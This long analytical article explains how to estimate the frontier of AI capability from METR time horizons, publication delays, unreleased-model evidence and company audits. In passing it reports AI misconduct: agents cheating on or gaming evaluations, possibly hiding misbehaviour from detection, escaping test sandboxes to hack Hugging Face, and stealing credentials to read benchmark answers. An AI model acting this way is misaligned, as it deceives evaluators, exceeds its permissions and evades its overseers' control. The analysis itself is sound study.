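| Drop | 16 × 4/3 = 21 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
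| Count as successes | 16 × 7/3 = 37 hours | more than 270 hours | not given |

The spread for Sol is much wider because METR's suite has few long tasks, and dropping the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative ones. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, so the test did not provide a useful upper limit.

Counting a run in which the model cheated as a success is reasonable only when the test is meant to measure the skill used to cheat, as a hacking test might be. Otherwise, evaluators can score those runs as failures or drop them. Scoring them as failures can underestimate the model, because it may have taken a shortcut on a task it could have solved honestly. Dropping them assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on similar ones where it did not cheat. This probably overestimates the model,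 since METR found that agents routinely resorted to deceptive or unauthorized actions when tasks were hard.

So 11.3 hours is the best starting point of the three figures, with 5 hours as a cautious minimum, though METR considers none of them robust. METR's interval for the 11.3-hour figure accounts for the limited number of tasks and attempts, but not for any cheating that reviewers missed.

A better solution is to close the loophole and run the task again. Testers can also make the rules clearer, because METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat. If neither is possible, testers can publish the horizon under more than one treatment of cheating, which at least shows how much the result depends on that choice. Smith reports in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* that an earlier OpenAI model had a horizon of 5.7 hours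 with cheating counted as failure and 13 hours with it counted as success. The ratio is 2.3, compared with at least 24 for Sol.

The newest models' scores may need a smaller correction for cheating. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But METR had warned after testing Sol that a sharp fall in visible misbehavior could also mean that models had learned to avoid detection. Low reported cheating rates are therefore most convincing when testers have read the transcripts of successful runs on the longest tasks, where a few undetected cheats can change the estimated time horizon most.

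## Working out how old the evidence is

Even after these corrections, a score describes a model from some point in the past. To bring it up to date, an estimator has to know when the model reached that level of ability, which may be months before the score appeared.

### One model's timeline

In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck and Anders say that Anthropic published results for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, about a month after its staff began using the model. METR tested an early version in March and published its figure on May 8, when the capability was about two months old.

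A better version than the one METR tested probably existed by that time. Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal checkpoint (a saved copy from the model's development) from a much stronger April version, which went to organisations Anthropic had chosen for early access. A score should therefore be given the date of the exact version tested.

Companies kept older models internal for longer before releasing them. Buck and Anders report that OpenAI finished pretraining, the long first phase of training, about seven months before it released GPT-4. They also say OpenAI kept its reasoning model o1 secret for ten months, counting from November 2023, when the Q* project already existed. Both figures probably overstate how long the finished capability existed before release, because GPT-4 still needed further training and an early Q* may have been much weaker than o1.

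Buck and Anders attribute the shorter delays since then to competition, and expect longer ones if one company pulls clearly ahead. By late 2026, safety had become another cause of delay. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would hold back its latest model for six weeks, and perhaps longer, to strengthen its safeguards. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic also limited its employees' use of the model. A model can therefore exist for some time before most staff can use it, and it counts toward the internal frontier during that time.

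In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) expects release delays to grow because preparing a model for the public takes a lot of work, from building misuse filters to teaching it to design slides, and little of that work helps a company with its own research. This prediction is based on incentives, but it is a good reason not to assume that last year's delay still applies.

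Outside testing adds its own delay. METR first adjusts its scaffold on a small practice set, then runs the model six times on each task and checks the results for cheating. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but breakdowns and faulty tasks often force restarts, and the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR's update log shows how much the delay to publication has varied:

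| Model | Released or announced | METR's figure published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | early August 2025 | August 6, 2025 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | December 19, 2025 | about 4 weeks |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | February 3, 2026 | over 2 months |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | February 4, 2026 | 1 to 2 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | February 20, 2026 | 2 weeks |
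| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026 | May 8, 2026 | 1 month |

Testing before release can remove this delay. Anthropic reported METR's findings on Mythos 5.1 in the system card it published with the model on September 1, 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the system card for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, also includes a METR report on the model's capabilities. Anthropic's staff had already been using Mythos 5.2 for real work. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions software migrations the company's engineers completed during prerelease testing, but not how long the testing lasted.

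Reviews are published even later. METR (2026) published its review of the AI research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on May 8, about three months after the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was much faster, appearing on November 5. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders got a recent conclusion they could not fully check.

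Policy papers then cite the published figures. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes METR's time-horizon chart as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. By December 2026, the February 2026 edition of that report will be ten months old, and the models it covers will be older.

### How far behind academic papers are

The delays are longest in academic research. Gringras and Salahshoor posted the first version of their audit, *Frontier Lag*, in May 2026 and revised it in September. They searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models in general or well-known ones by name, and found 112,303 records. They used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, which left 18,574 papers that had tested named models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education.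 The main result covers the 12,668 papers whose model had an ECI score.

When a paper tested several models, Gringras and Salahshoor normally counted the best one in their audit. When the test date was missing, they assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later.

The result depends heavily on the assumed delay between testing and publication. Under the 180-day rule, the median gap to the best public model of the time is 10.45 ECI points. It would be 3.83 points with a 365-day delay and 14.84 with no delay. The no-delay figure is also useful because, for papers with no test date, it measures the gap on the day of publication, when people first read the results. At the pace of progress between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, roughly one point a month, that gap would take about 15 months to close.

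The gap varied widely around the median. About 17% of papers tested the best public model of the time, while 983 papers from 2025 and 2026 tested nothing newer than the GPT-3.5 generation and had a median gap of 29 points. The audit counted an unspecified "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5, so some of these papers may have used a better model. Assigning such mentions to whichever model ChatGPT probably ran at the time lowers the overall median gap to 9 points. The gap also grew by about 4 points with each year of publication.

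Papers often left out the settings that a reader would need to interpret the score:

| Detail | Share of papers that gave it |
|---|---|
| Whether reasoning mode was on (abstract) | 2.2% |
| Whether reasoning mode was on (full text) | 21.2% |
| Whether the model had tools (full text) | 5.6% |
| When the test took place (full text) | 18.4% |
| Every setting that applied (full text) | 1.2% |

The figures for reasoning and tools cover only models that had those features, and the full-text figures come from the roughly one-quarter of papers that the audit could read in full. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested.

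The audit did not rerun any experiments, so it does not show how many of the papers' conclusions a newer model would overturn. For estimating the current frontier, the successes a paper reports are usually more informative than the failures. If an old model with unknown settings could do a task, today's best model probably can too, but an old model's failure is weak evidence that today's best model would also fail.

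*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measures the delay in months instead of ECI points. For each of 11,628 medical papers, it identifies the newest model named in the title or abstract, if any. The average time from that model's release to the paper's publication rose from four months in early 2023 to 18 months in the second quarter of 2026.

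Randomised trials, the most rigorous of these studies, tested some of the oldest models. The median trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for preprints (papers posted before peer review). Of the trials, 62% used a model family that its developer had discontinued. Among papers on families still in development, trials were no further behind than other studies, so the slowness of trials does not seem to be the main reason they tested older models. That comparison includes only 22 trials, but it suggests that researchers could make trials more current by choosing newer models.

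### Carrying a score forward

To update a score, an estimator first attaches the date at which the capability existed, then adds the progress expected since. On a scale of points such as the ECI, the calculation is:

estimate today = score + monthly progress × months since that date

Time horizons grow by doubling, so the formula for them is:

horizon today = old horizon × 2^(time elapsed / doubling time)

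Early 2026 provides a simple backtest. Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which held the January record of about five hours. Extrapolating from five hours over that period gives 6.4 hours with METR's original doubling time of seven months, or 7.5 hours with the newer 131 days. Both figures are well below METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, though within that estimate's very wide interval.

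Any published results for a newer model are usually a better guide than the time elapsed since the older one. Extrapolating the 12 hours over the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview gives about 17 hours. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* instead estimated 87 hours by treating the new model as an unusually large jump. METR's interval for the early version, which had an upper end of 55 hours, fits the lower figure better but doesn't rule out a large jump, especially for the stronger April version.

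The public frontier also moves in steps. If companies release a model every three months and each is three points better than the last, assuming a steady gain of one point a month will overestimate the public frontier by almost three points on the day before a release. An estimator should therefore check which models have come out since the tested one. If none have, only better elicitation can have moved the public frontier.

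A new release may move the frontier only slightly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, three weeks after Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It matched or exceeded them on many evaluations, but Anthropic rated it only equal to or slightly better than Mythos 5.1 in AI research.

The hardest part is choosing the rate of progress, because it may have increased. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times being unsurprising. Suppose a score is four months old and the historical rate is one point a month. The correction would be 4 points at the historical rate, 8 at twice that rate, and about 5 to 12 across METR's range.

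Doubling every correction would be premature. METR's estimate covers only one company, and faster research may not raise benchmark scores by the same proportion. In September, Anthropic said its own measures did not show a sustained doubling in its pace of development due to AI. This doesn't contradict METR's estimate, which attributed only about 80% of the acceleration to AI. A reasonable range would use the historical rate for its low end and twice that rate for its high end. However, if the historical rate comes from recent months, it already includes some of the acceleration, and doubling it would count that part twice.

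Uncertainty about the rate of improvement matters more for older scores. If scores rise by between one and two points a month, updating a month-old score to the present adds 1 point of uncertainty, while updating a ten-month-old score adds 10. A rough test of a recent model can therefore be more useful than a precise test of an old one. Economists similarly rely on early surveys before they have production data.

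### Allowing for models without scores

The newest models are always under-represented in a dataset of scores. Epidemiologists have the same problem during an outbreak. Doctors and laboratories take time to report cases, so a graph of cases by date of illness seems to fall at its right-hand end even when the outbreak is growing. Epidemiologists correct for this using past delays. If 40% of cases are normally reported within a week, 200 reports of people who fell ill a week ago suggest a true total of about 500.

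The same method can estimate how many recent AI models still lack scores. If a tester normally publishes half of its scores within a month of a model's release, and it has published three for models released a month ago, about three more will probably follow. But this estimates only the number of missing models, and the frontier depends on the best model. If delays had nothing to do with ability, the best of the six would have an even chance of being among the three without scores.

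Testing delays may depend on how capable a model is. METR gives priority to tests that inform its assessments of risks from autonomous AI, so it may test the strongest models sooner. But those models are also the hardest to measure, which may delay their results.

The delays in the table above are likely to be too short on average, because the table includes only models that METR had finished testing. After its May 2026 update, METR's page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as having no time horizon. An estimator should include such models when calculating the typical delay, treating their wait so far as a minimum (a censored reading, like a time horizon of "at least 16 hours"). METR skips some models altogether, so a few of these may never get a time horizon.

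An estimator can allow for the missing scores by fitting the trend only to models released before some cutoff, such as three months ago, since most of their scores should have arrived by now. The estimator can then extend that trend to the present and check the result against any other evidence about the newer models. An apparent slowdown in the last few weeks of data is not evidence of a real one until the missing scores arrive.

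Waiting for newer results will not fill every gap. For example, the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues covers only public models, so estimates of the internal frontier need a further correction.

### Counting the same delay twice

That further correction is easy to count twice. Suppose a model earns a score of 150, progress is one point a month, and the company always releases its models two months after staff begin using them:

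| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1 | Staff begin using the model |
| May 1 | The company releases it |
| July 1 | An outside tester publishes its score |
| September 1 | The estimator needs a figure for today |

The public frontier has had four months to advance since the release, so its estimate is 154. For the internal frontier, counting the six months since March 1 gives 156, and so does adding a two-month internal lead to the public estimate. Doing both would count the release delay twice and give 158. Adding another two months for the testing delay would raise the estimate to 160, but the four months since the release already include the testing time.

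Delays can also overlap, so it is safer to subtract one date from another than to add up typical delays. Mythos Preview spent about a month in internal use before Anthropic published its results, and METR took between five and ten weeks from testing the model to publishing a score. Adding those delays could give an age of up to three months, but the capability was only about two months old, because METR had tested the model while it was still internal.

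Counting from the start of staff use has another advantage when companies change how long they hold models back. If the company in the example began waiting four months instead of two, the estimate of 156 would not change, but adding the old two-month lead to the latest public model would give a figure two points too low. Companies often don't say when their staff began using a model, and outsiders then have to start from the release date and estimate the internal lead separately.

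## Reading outside signs of unreleased models

To estimate the internal lead, an outsider can look at proofs that unreleased models have produced, security incidents that involved them, staff accounts, leaks and the companies' computing budgets. These sources are good evidence that stronger models exist, but much weaker evidence of how far ahead they are.

### Mathematical proofs

A computer-checked proof is the strongest of these signs, because outsiders can confirm it without trusting the company. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The community behind Lean, a proof-checking language, verified the proof. The best unreleased models were therefore at least capable of producing this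 proof with an expert's help.

Few outsiders expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was around 2035 just before the announcement, and had been in the 2040s in July. Mowshowitz adds that many forecasters don't update old predictions, so the real error was probably smaller, but still years.

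Published failures can go out of date just as quickly. In August Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis but had improved a related result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the relevant points (the zeros of a certain function) obey the hypothesis, and Claude raised this minimum to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* pointed out that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution, but the proof existed three months later.

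Alpöge's account shows why the proof does not measure the model alone. He writes that he steered the work towards combining two ideas from a simplified setting, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. His timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6, six weeks before the proof was complete. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how far the model would have got without Alpöge's expertise in number theory and OpenAI's result.

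Companies also choose which results to publish. Suppose a model tries 1,000 open problems and has an independent 0.5% chance of solving each. It will probably solve about five, and it has a 99% chance of solving at least one. If the company publishes only the successes, the public sees about five proofs and none of the roughly 995 failures. Five proofs from ten attempts would point to a far stronger model, but the announcement could look the same. According to the Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on October 6, all from a model it had never released. Readers can't calculate the model's success rate from that count without knowing how many problems it tried.

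Using problems chosen by outsiders avoids much of this selection. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model in February on all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge written by leading mathematicians. Because the number of attempts is known, failures count toward the success rate. Ten problems give only a rough rate, but they are better evidence of typical ability than ten proofs the company picked itself.

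A model may achieve a spectacular result partly because people had approached the problem in the wrong way. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard says belief in the conjecture had probably held mathematicians back. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck says the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". The disproof is still a strong result, but it does not show that the model would do equally well on a problem that experts had already tried to solve in every way they could.

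Specialists also have to check that a result is new. Mentat's *The redemption proof* reports that in October 2025 OpenAI claimed its model had solved ten Erdős problems. Within days, Thomas Bloom, who keeps the standard list of Erdős problems, showed that the model had only found solutions already in print. Checking the proofs by computer would not have revealed this, because it tests only whether they are correct.

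An unreleased model's result is evidence of an internal lead only if public models could not have matched it. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the company credited it with resolving or making "substantial progress" on decades-old problems in fields from geometry to cryptography. Solving an open problem is therefore no longer a sign of a secret model. The Riemann proof is better evidence because it was much harder, but even a large difference in difficulty does not give a precise estimate of the lead in months.

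### A stronger model or a larger budget

A company can also achieve more than its customers by running the same model for longer. Anthropic used an internal research model to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. A team of agents finished in just under two weeks, using about six billion output tokens and a scaffold that split the proof into smaller theorems. Anthropic described the model as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, which customers could already use, so the result mostly shows what a large budget and a good scaffold can do.

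The six-billion-token budget was far beyond an ordinary user's. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, prices a 36-hour research run of 31 million tokens at about $1,250 and estimates that a fully used $200-a-month plan would allow about 3 million tokens in the same time. At those rates, six billion tokens would cost about $240,000, and the plan would allow less than 1% of them in two weeks. But a business or a government could pay for that many tokens, so this advantage belongs in the elicitation correction, not the internal lead.

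When a company publishes a score with its budget, an estimator can separate the two effects by extending the public model's curve. Take these hypothetical results:

| Model | Tokens per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best public model | 1 million | 40% |
| Best public model | 10 million | 48% |
| Internal model | 100 million | 60% |

An internal model that scores 60% using 100 million tokens seems to be 20 points ahead of a public model that scores 40% using 1 million. But the public model gains 8 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, so it would score about 56% at 100 million if that continued. Only 4 of the 20 points would then come from the internal model being stronger. If public models improve by 2 points a month on this test, the apparent lead shrinks from ten months to two. If the public model instead levelled off at 48%, the stronger model would account for 12 points, or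 six months.

Companies often leave out the information that this calculation needs. OpenAI's gold-medal mathematics model, for example, scored 35 out of 42 points on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. One of its developers told Scientific American that the team had also increased the time the model could spend thinking, but critics quoted by The Decoder complained that OpenAI had not disclosed the costs. OpenAI gave more information in May 2026. After checking the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, it measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing power. The resulting curve is the kind this calculation needs, but it covers only one problem, chosen because a model had already solved it.

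### Security incidents

A break-in is harder to dismiss than a benchmark score because the target is real. Huxiu reports that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that a pre-release model had helped hundreds of AI agents escape their isolated test environment and break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If that account is right, the model existed by July and could do serious hacking when it worked in large numbers.

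Such an incident is weaker evidence of the model's general level. One poorly defended server may be enough for a break-in, and hundreds of agents get many chances to find it. Of two equally capable models, the one more inclined to break rules will also cause more incidents. A company that monitors its models closely will discover more of them, so a rising count may reflect better monitoring, worse behavior or greater ability.

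Incidents can cast doubt on other evidence about the same model. Citing insiders, Huxiu also describes an unreleased Anthropic model that stole credentials during a difficult benchmark, broke out of its test environment and read the answers. This would take real hacking skill, but it would also make the model's score on that benchmark worthless unless the testers caught the cheating.

A model that was unreleased at the time of an incident may since have been released, and if so it no longer counts toward the lead of internal models over public ones. An estimator can treat a confirmed incident as a minimum for hacking ability on that date, but should be cautious about applying it to anything else.

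### Staff accounts and leaks

People inside AI companies can compare internal and public models directly. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the two companies' internal debates. They said that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones and that these models are difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. Some sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

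Two dozen sources are much better than one, but they aren't independent if many of them saw the same demonstration or heard about the same test, as they may have. People who are worried have more reason to talk to a reporter, and staff at a company that sells AI may gain from its reputation for powerful models. The biggest problem is that "far more powerful" could describe a model two months ahead or one a year ahead.

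A rough calculation shows how much such a report should change an estimate. Suppose an estimator gives a 25% chance to a lead of more than six months, or odds of 1 to 3. If a report like this is twice as likely to appear when the lead is long as when it is short, the odds become 2 to 3, and the chance rises to 40%. A second article that relies on the same people should barely change the estimate further. The factor of two is a judgement, but to choose it the estimator has to consider how often staff would talk this way even if the lead were short.

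Specific statements from named people are easier to check. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reports that in September Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote that Astra had been "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its release. He said it had made his team so productive that some plans moved forward by six months. That figure describes product plans, not Astra's lead over public models. Sottiaux also had an obvious interest in praising a product that had just gone on sale. But Astra was public by then, so outsiders could test whether it was as good as he suggested, which they cannot do with the models Mills's sources described.

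Leaks are most useful as evidence that a project exists. The 2023 rumours about Q*, the forerunner of OpenAI's o1, were right that the project existed but did not establish how capable it was. Because people tend to remember the leaks that came true, an estimator who wants to rely on rumours should record and date them as they appear, then later count how many proved accurate. Until then, a leak is a reason to look for other evidence and perhaps to raise the upper end of the estimate a little.

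### Computing capacity and spending

A company needs computing power to train a stronger model and run many copies of it, so its capacity limits what it could be hiding. According to OpenAI's figures, which Liberty also reports, by mid-August the company's researchers were using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices.

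But heavy use does not require an unreleased model, since staff could spend the same amount on a public one. Estimates of the difference in computing power also vary enormously. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that companies run their AIs with something like 10,000 times more computing power than the public does. Parekh's comparison with a $200 plan gives a factor of about ten, and the Fermat project gives a factor of over 200. These figures describe different users and different jobs, and Wildeford's reads as an offhand remark.

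Spending can indicate how fast the frontier is moving. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests watching the price of computing power, which should rise if better algorithms increase the value of each chip faster than manufacturers can supply new ones. But a memory shortage or a surge in ordinary customers can also raise prices.

*METR Time Horizons* notes that AI companies' revenue, models' time horizons and effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) are each growing about tenfold a year. The post leans towards coincidence as the explanation. If the growth rate is right, a model 2.5 months ahead would have about 1.6 times the effective compute (10^(2.5/12)), and one six months ahead about 3.2 times. A one-year lead would require about ten times the effective compute, and anyone who claims such a lead should be able to explain where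 that advantage came from.

A company's published computing capacity is rarely enough to establish how far its unreleased models are ahead of its released ones, because companies divide their chips between training, research and customers and seldom disclose the split. New data centers also take time to affect models. Capacity is therefore more useful for questioning claims of a very large lead than for estimating the lead.

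### The case for a short lead

In a spring 2026 post written with Anders, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research estimated that working inside a frontier AI company would be worth about 2.5 months of foresight. He imagined a crystal ball showing everything he would know some months later, and asked how far ahead it would have to show to be as useful to him for making AI go well as a job at the company. People often mistake this figure for an estimate of the internal lead.

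The figure therefore covers much more than capabilities. Shlegeris thought the most important inside information concerned how companies train models to behave safely. He also regularly talks to company staff and hears rumours, so a less connected outsider would learn more from the job than he would. An employee learns mainly about one company, so the figure does not describe the best model across all companies. Shlegeris was not very sure of the figure, though it was close to the median view of the staff he had asked.

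He thought that, on capabilities alone, competition between companies left staff little better informed than outsiders. He pointed out that outsiders also learn about some models before they can use them, as when Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview. A company can therefore have a large lead in capability and still keep few secrets about it.

The measured gaps from 2026 depend on what counts as a release:

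| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 2.5 months | The value of inside information to Shlegeris |
| 6 weeks | Time from the first staff use of Mythos, on February 24, to the release of Mythos Preview to selected partners |
| More than 4 months | Time from that first use to a general release, which was still pending in late June |
| About 5 points | Average difference between Anthropic's internal and public models on its own version of the ECI |

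*Beware delaying public deployment* gives the February date and the four-month wait. The lead from Mythos was six weeks if partners count as outsiders, but at least three times as long for the general public.

The 5-point gap comes from Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public*, which compares the best internal and public models day by day from late February to late September. It uses a chart from METR's review of Anthropic that dates each internal model from when most employees could use it. Before the recent acceleration, Anthropic's models gained about 15.5 points a year on this scale. At that rate, 5 points is about four months of progress, and at twice that rate it is about two months. The result covers only one company. The true gap may be larger because, as Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes, METR did not have unrestricted access to unreleased models.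 It may also be smaller if partner-only models count as public.

### The case for a large and growing lead

Others think the pressure to release has weakened since spring. *Beware delaying public deployment* lists several causes of delay unrelated to commercial competition. Anthropic held Mythos back voluntarily, and the US government put export controls on Claude Fable and restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to Mills, people at both companies have since discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

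Patel argues that companies also have incentives to hold back their strongest models. A leading company may expect to earn more by reaching far more capable AI first than by selling its current model, and each release could provoke a public or political reaction, especially if AI starts replacing office workers. He also notes that the same release delay leaves a larger gap between released and unreleased models when progress speeds up. With a three-month delay, the gap is 3 points if models gain one point a month and 6 points if they gain two.

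Shlegeris had allowed for longer delays if one company pulled well ahead of its rivals. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether any company has such a lead, or whether safety concerns are now causing longer delays without one.

A safety delay may slow work inside the company as well as public releases, so it does not always widen the gap between internal and public models. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. If a company starts training its next model two months late and releases it two months late, both the internal and public frontiers have slowed. The gap grows only when staff keep using and improving unreleased models during the delay.

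### What would tell them apart

The clearest test of whether the lead is growing is the time between first staff use and release across several consecutive models, with partner access and general release recorded separately. If Shlegeris's view still holds, these intervals should stay short, with occasional exceptions. If the lead is growing, they should lengthen, and companies should more often already be using a stronger model when they release its predecessor. One six-week delay is consistent with both views, since it could be one of the exceptions.

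Released models can also help estimate how far ahead an unreleased model was. Suppose an internal model solves six of ten new research problems in November, and the best public model does as well in February with the same budget. The internal model's lead in that field was about three months. The February test needs fresh problems of similar difficulty to avoid contamination. If public models still could not match the result after a year, that would be much stronger evidence of a large lead.

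A third sign would be a change in what companies sell. Mills reports that some people favor keeping frontier models internal and giving outsiders their benefits through products for science, business and other fields. Products could then keep improving while the models that outsiders can test do not, which would make the public frontier a poor starting point for estimating the internal one.

The gaps measured so far fit a lead of a few months better than a lead of a year, but most of them predate the debates that Mills describes. Staff accounts and recent delays are good reasons to raise the upper end of the range. They would justify a much higher central estimate only if the time between staff use and release also began to lengthen.

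## Testing and auditing unreleased models inside the companies

The most direct way to learn about the internal frontier is to test unreleased models or study their developers' data on them. During 2026, AI companies let METR do both and published more of their own internal measurements. This evidence is better than leaks or staff accounts, but the companies controlled how much METR could share.

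### The best models of four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models for a pilot exercise in February and March 2026, along with information about how their own staff used them. METR based its capability findings partly on six benchmarks, four of them its own, and on eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. It also used the absence of some events as evidence. For example, if an AI could run a large project alone, its developer would probably be using it that way, so the lack of such use is some evidence that the AI couldn't.

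The agents were already doing significant engineering work inside the companies. They could complete projects that take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, as in rebuilding a program, finding security flaws or making code run faster. They were much weaker at tasks that needed strategic judgement, stealth or a good sense of what an opponent would do. The capabilities of the strongest internal models were therefore uneven in much the same way as those of public models.

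METR's time horizons from about the same time give a rough idea of the gap. METR estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which was still internal, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was already public. The 95% intervals overlap almost completely. But an unusually easy set of tasks would have raised both estimates, so the order of the two models is more certain than the intervals suggest, although the size of the gap is not.

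According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve which non-public evidence was published. An outside tester can also do little to confirm that a company has shared its best model, and a stronger one may finish training a week after the test ends. It is therefore safest to treat these results as a minimum for the capabilities of a company's internal models on the date of the test.

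METR argues that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is more promising than assessing one model when it goes on sale. Its reasons concern safety, but regular assessments would also help estimate current capabilities, because a company's strongest internal model can change several times between releases.

### A quick test that found no ceiling

In June, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran a shorter, more modest exercise. It tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find out quickly what the model could not do. Mythos 5 generally did better than the early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved. METR could not set an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities and said it would need more hard tasks to do so.

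METR nevertheless described the results as consistent with roughly on-trend progress. This is weak support by itself, because a test with too few hard tasks might give the same result for a model well above the trend. Anthropic also shared a small amount of extra evidence for the same conclusion, but outsiders cannot judge its strength.

Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to make a more confident assessment.

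### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR got much more information in the autumn. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's researchers were at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and put in as much time as two or three full-time employees. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

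METR wanted to know how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Its main public evidence was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AECI includes models that Anthropic hasn't released, so it can show progress months before outsiders would otherwise see it.

METR compared the growth of AECI scores since October 2025 with their growth between March 2024 and October 2025. The main estimate is that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast, which amounts to nearly two years of the old progress in one. On the earlier trend of about 15.5 points a year, it means a gain of about 29 points. The published figures vary with the data and the method:

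| Rate compared with the earlier one | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR's main analysis of the AECI |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | The AECI under other choices of analysis |
| 1.4 times | The same kind of analysis with models from all developers |
| About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) | METR's overall judgement, including evidence it could not publish |

The 95% interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for uncertainty about the method. Depending on the method, the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean Anthropic has hardly accelerated, to 2.9.

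The figure of 1.4 is harder to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the other companies' scores may be the misleading ones. An estimator updating an old score for an Anthropic model has reason to use a rate near 1.9, but 1.4 is a better starting point for the industry as a whole.

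All these figures concern scores on well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to wider ability uncertain. Some news coverage left out this limitation. For instance, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year before. AI could be improving at quite a different rate on work whose success is slow to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction, an example given by Newsroom America.

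Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. In the formula behind the original index, with α = 1, raising a score from 50% to 52% adds 0.08 to a model's estimated capability, while raising it from 95% to 97% adds 0.53. A two-point error near the top of a test therefore changes the estimate more than six times as much as one near the middle.

### A single jump or a faster climb

Unreleased models made a large difference to METR's conclusion. Scores for Anthropic's later internal models kept rising faster than the old trend. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at the company's public models could argue that scores jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise rose at the old rate. Including the internal models raised the estimated rate from about 1.7 times, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9 times.

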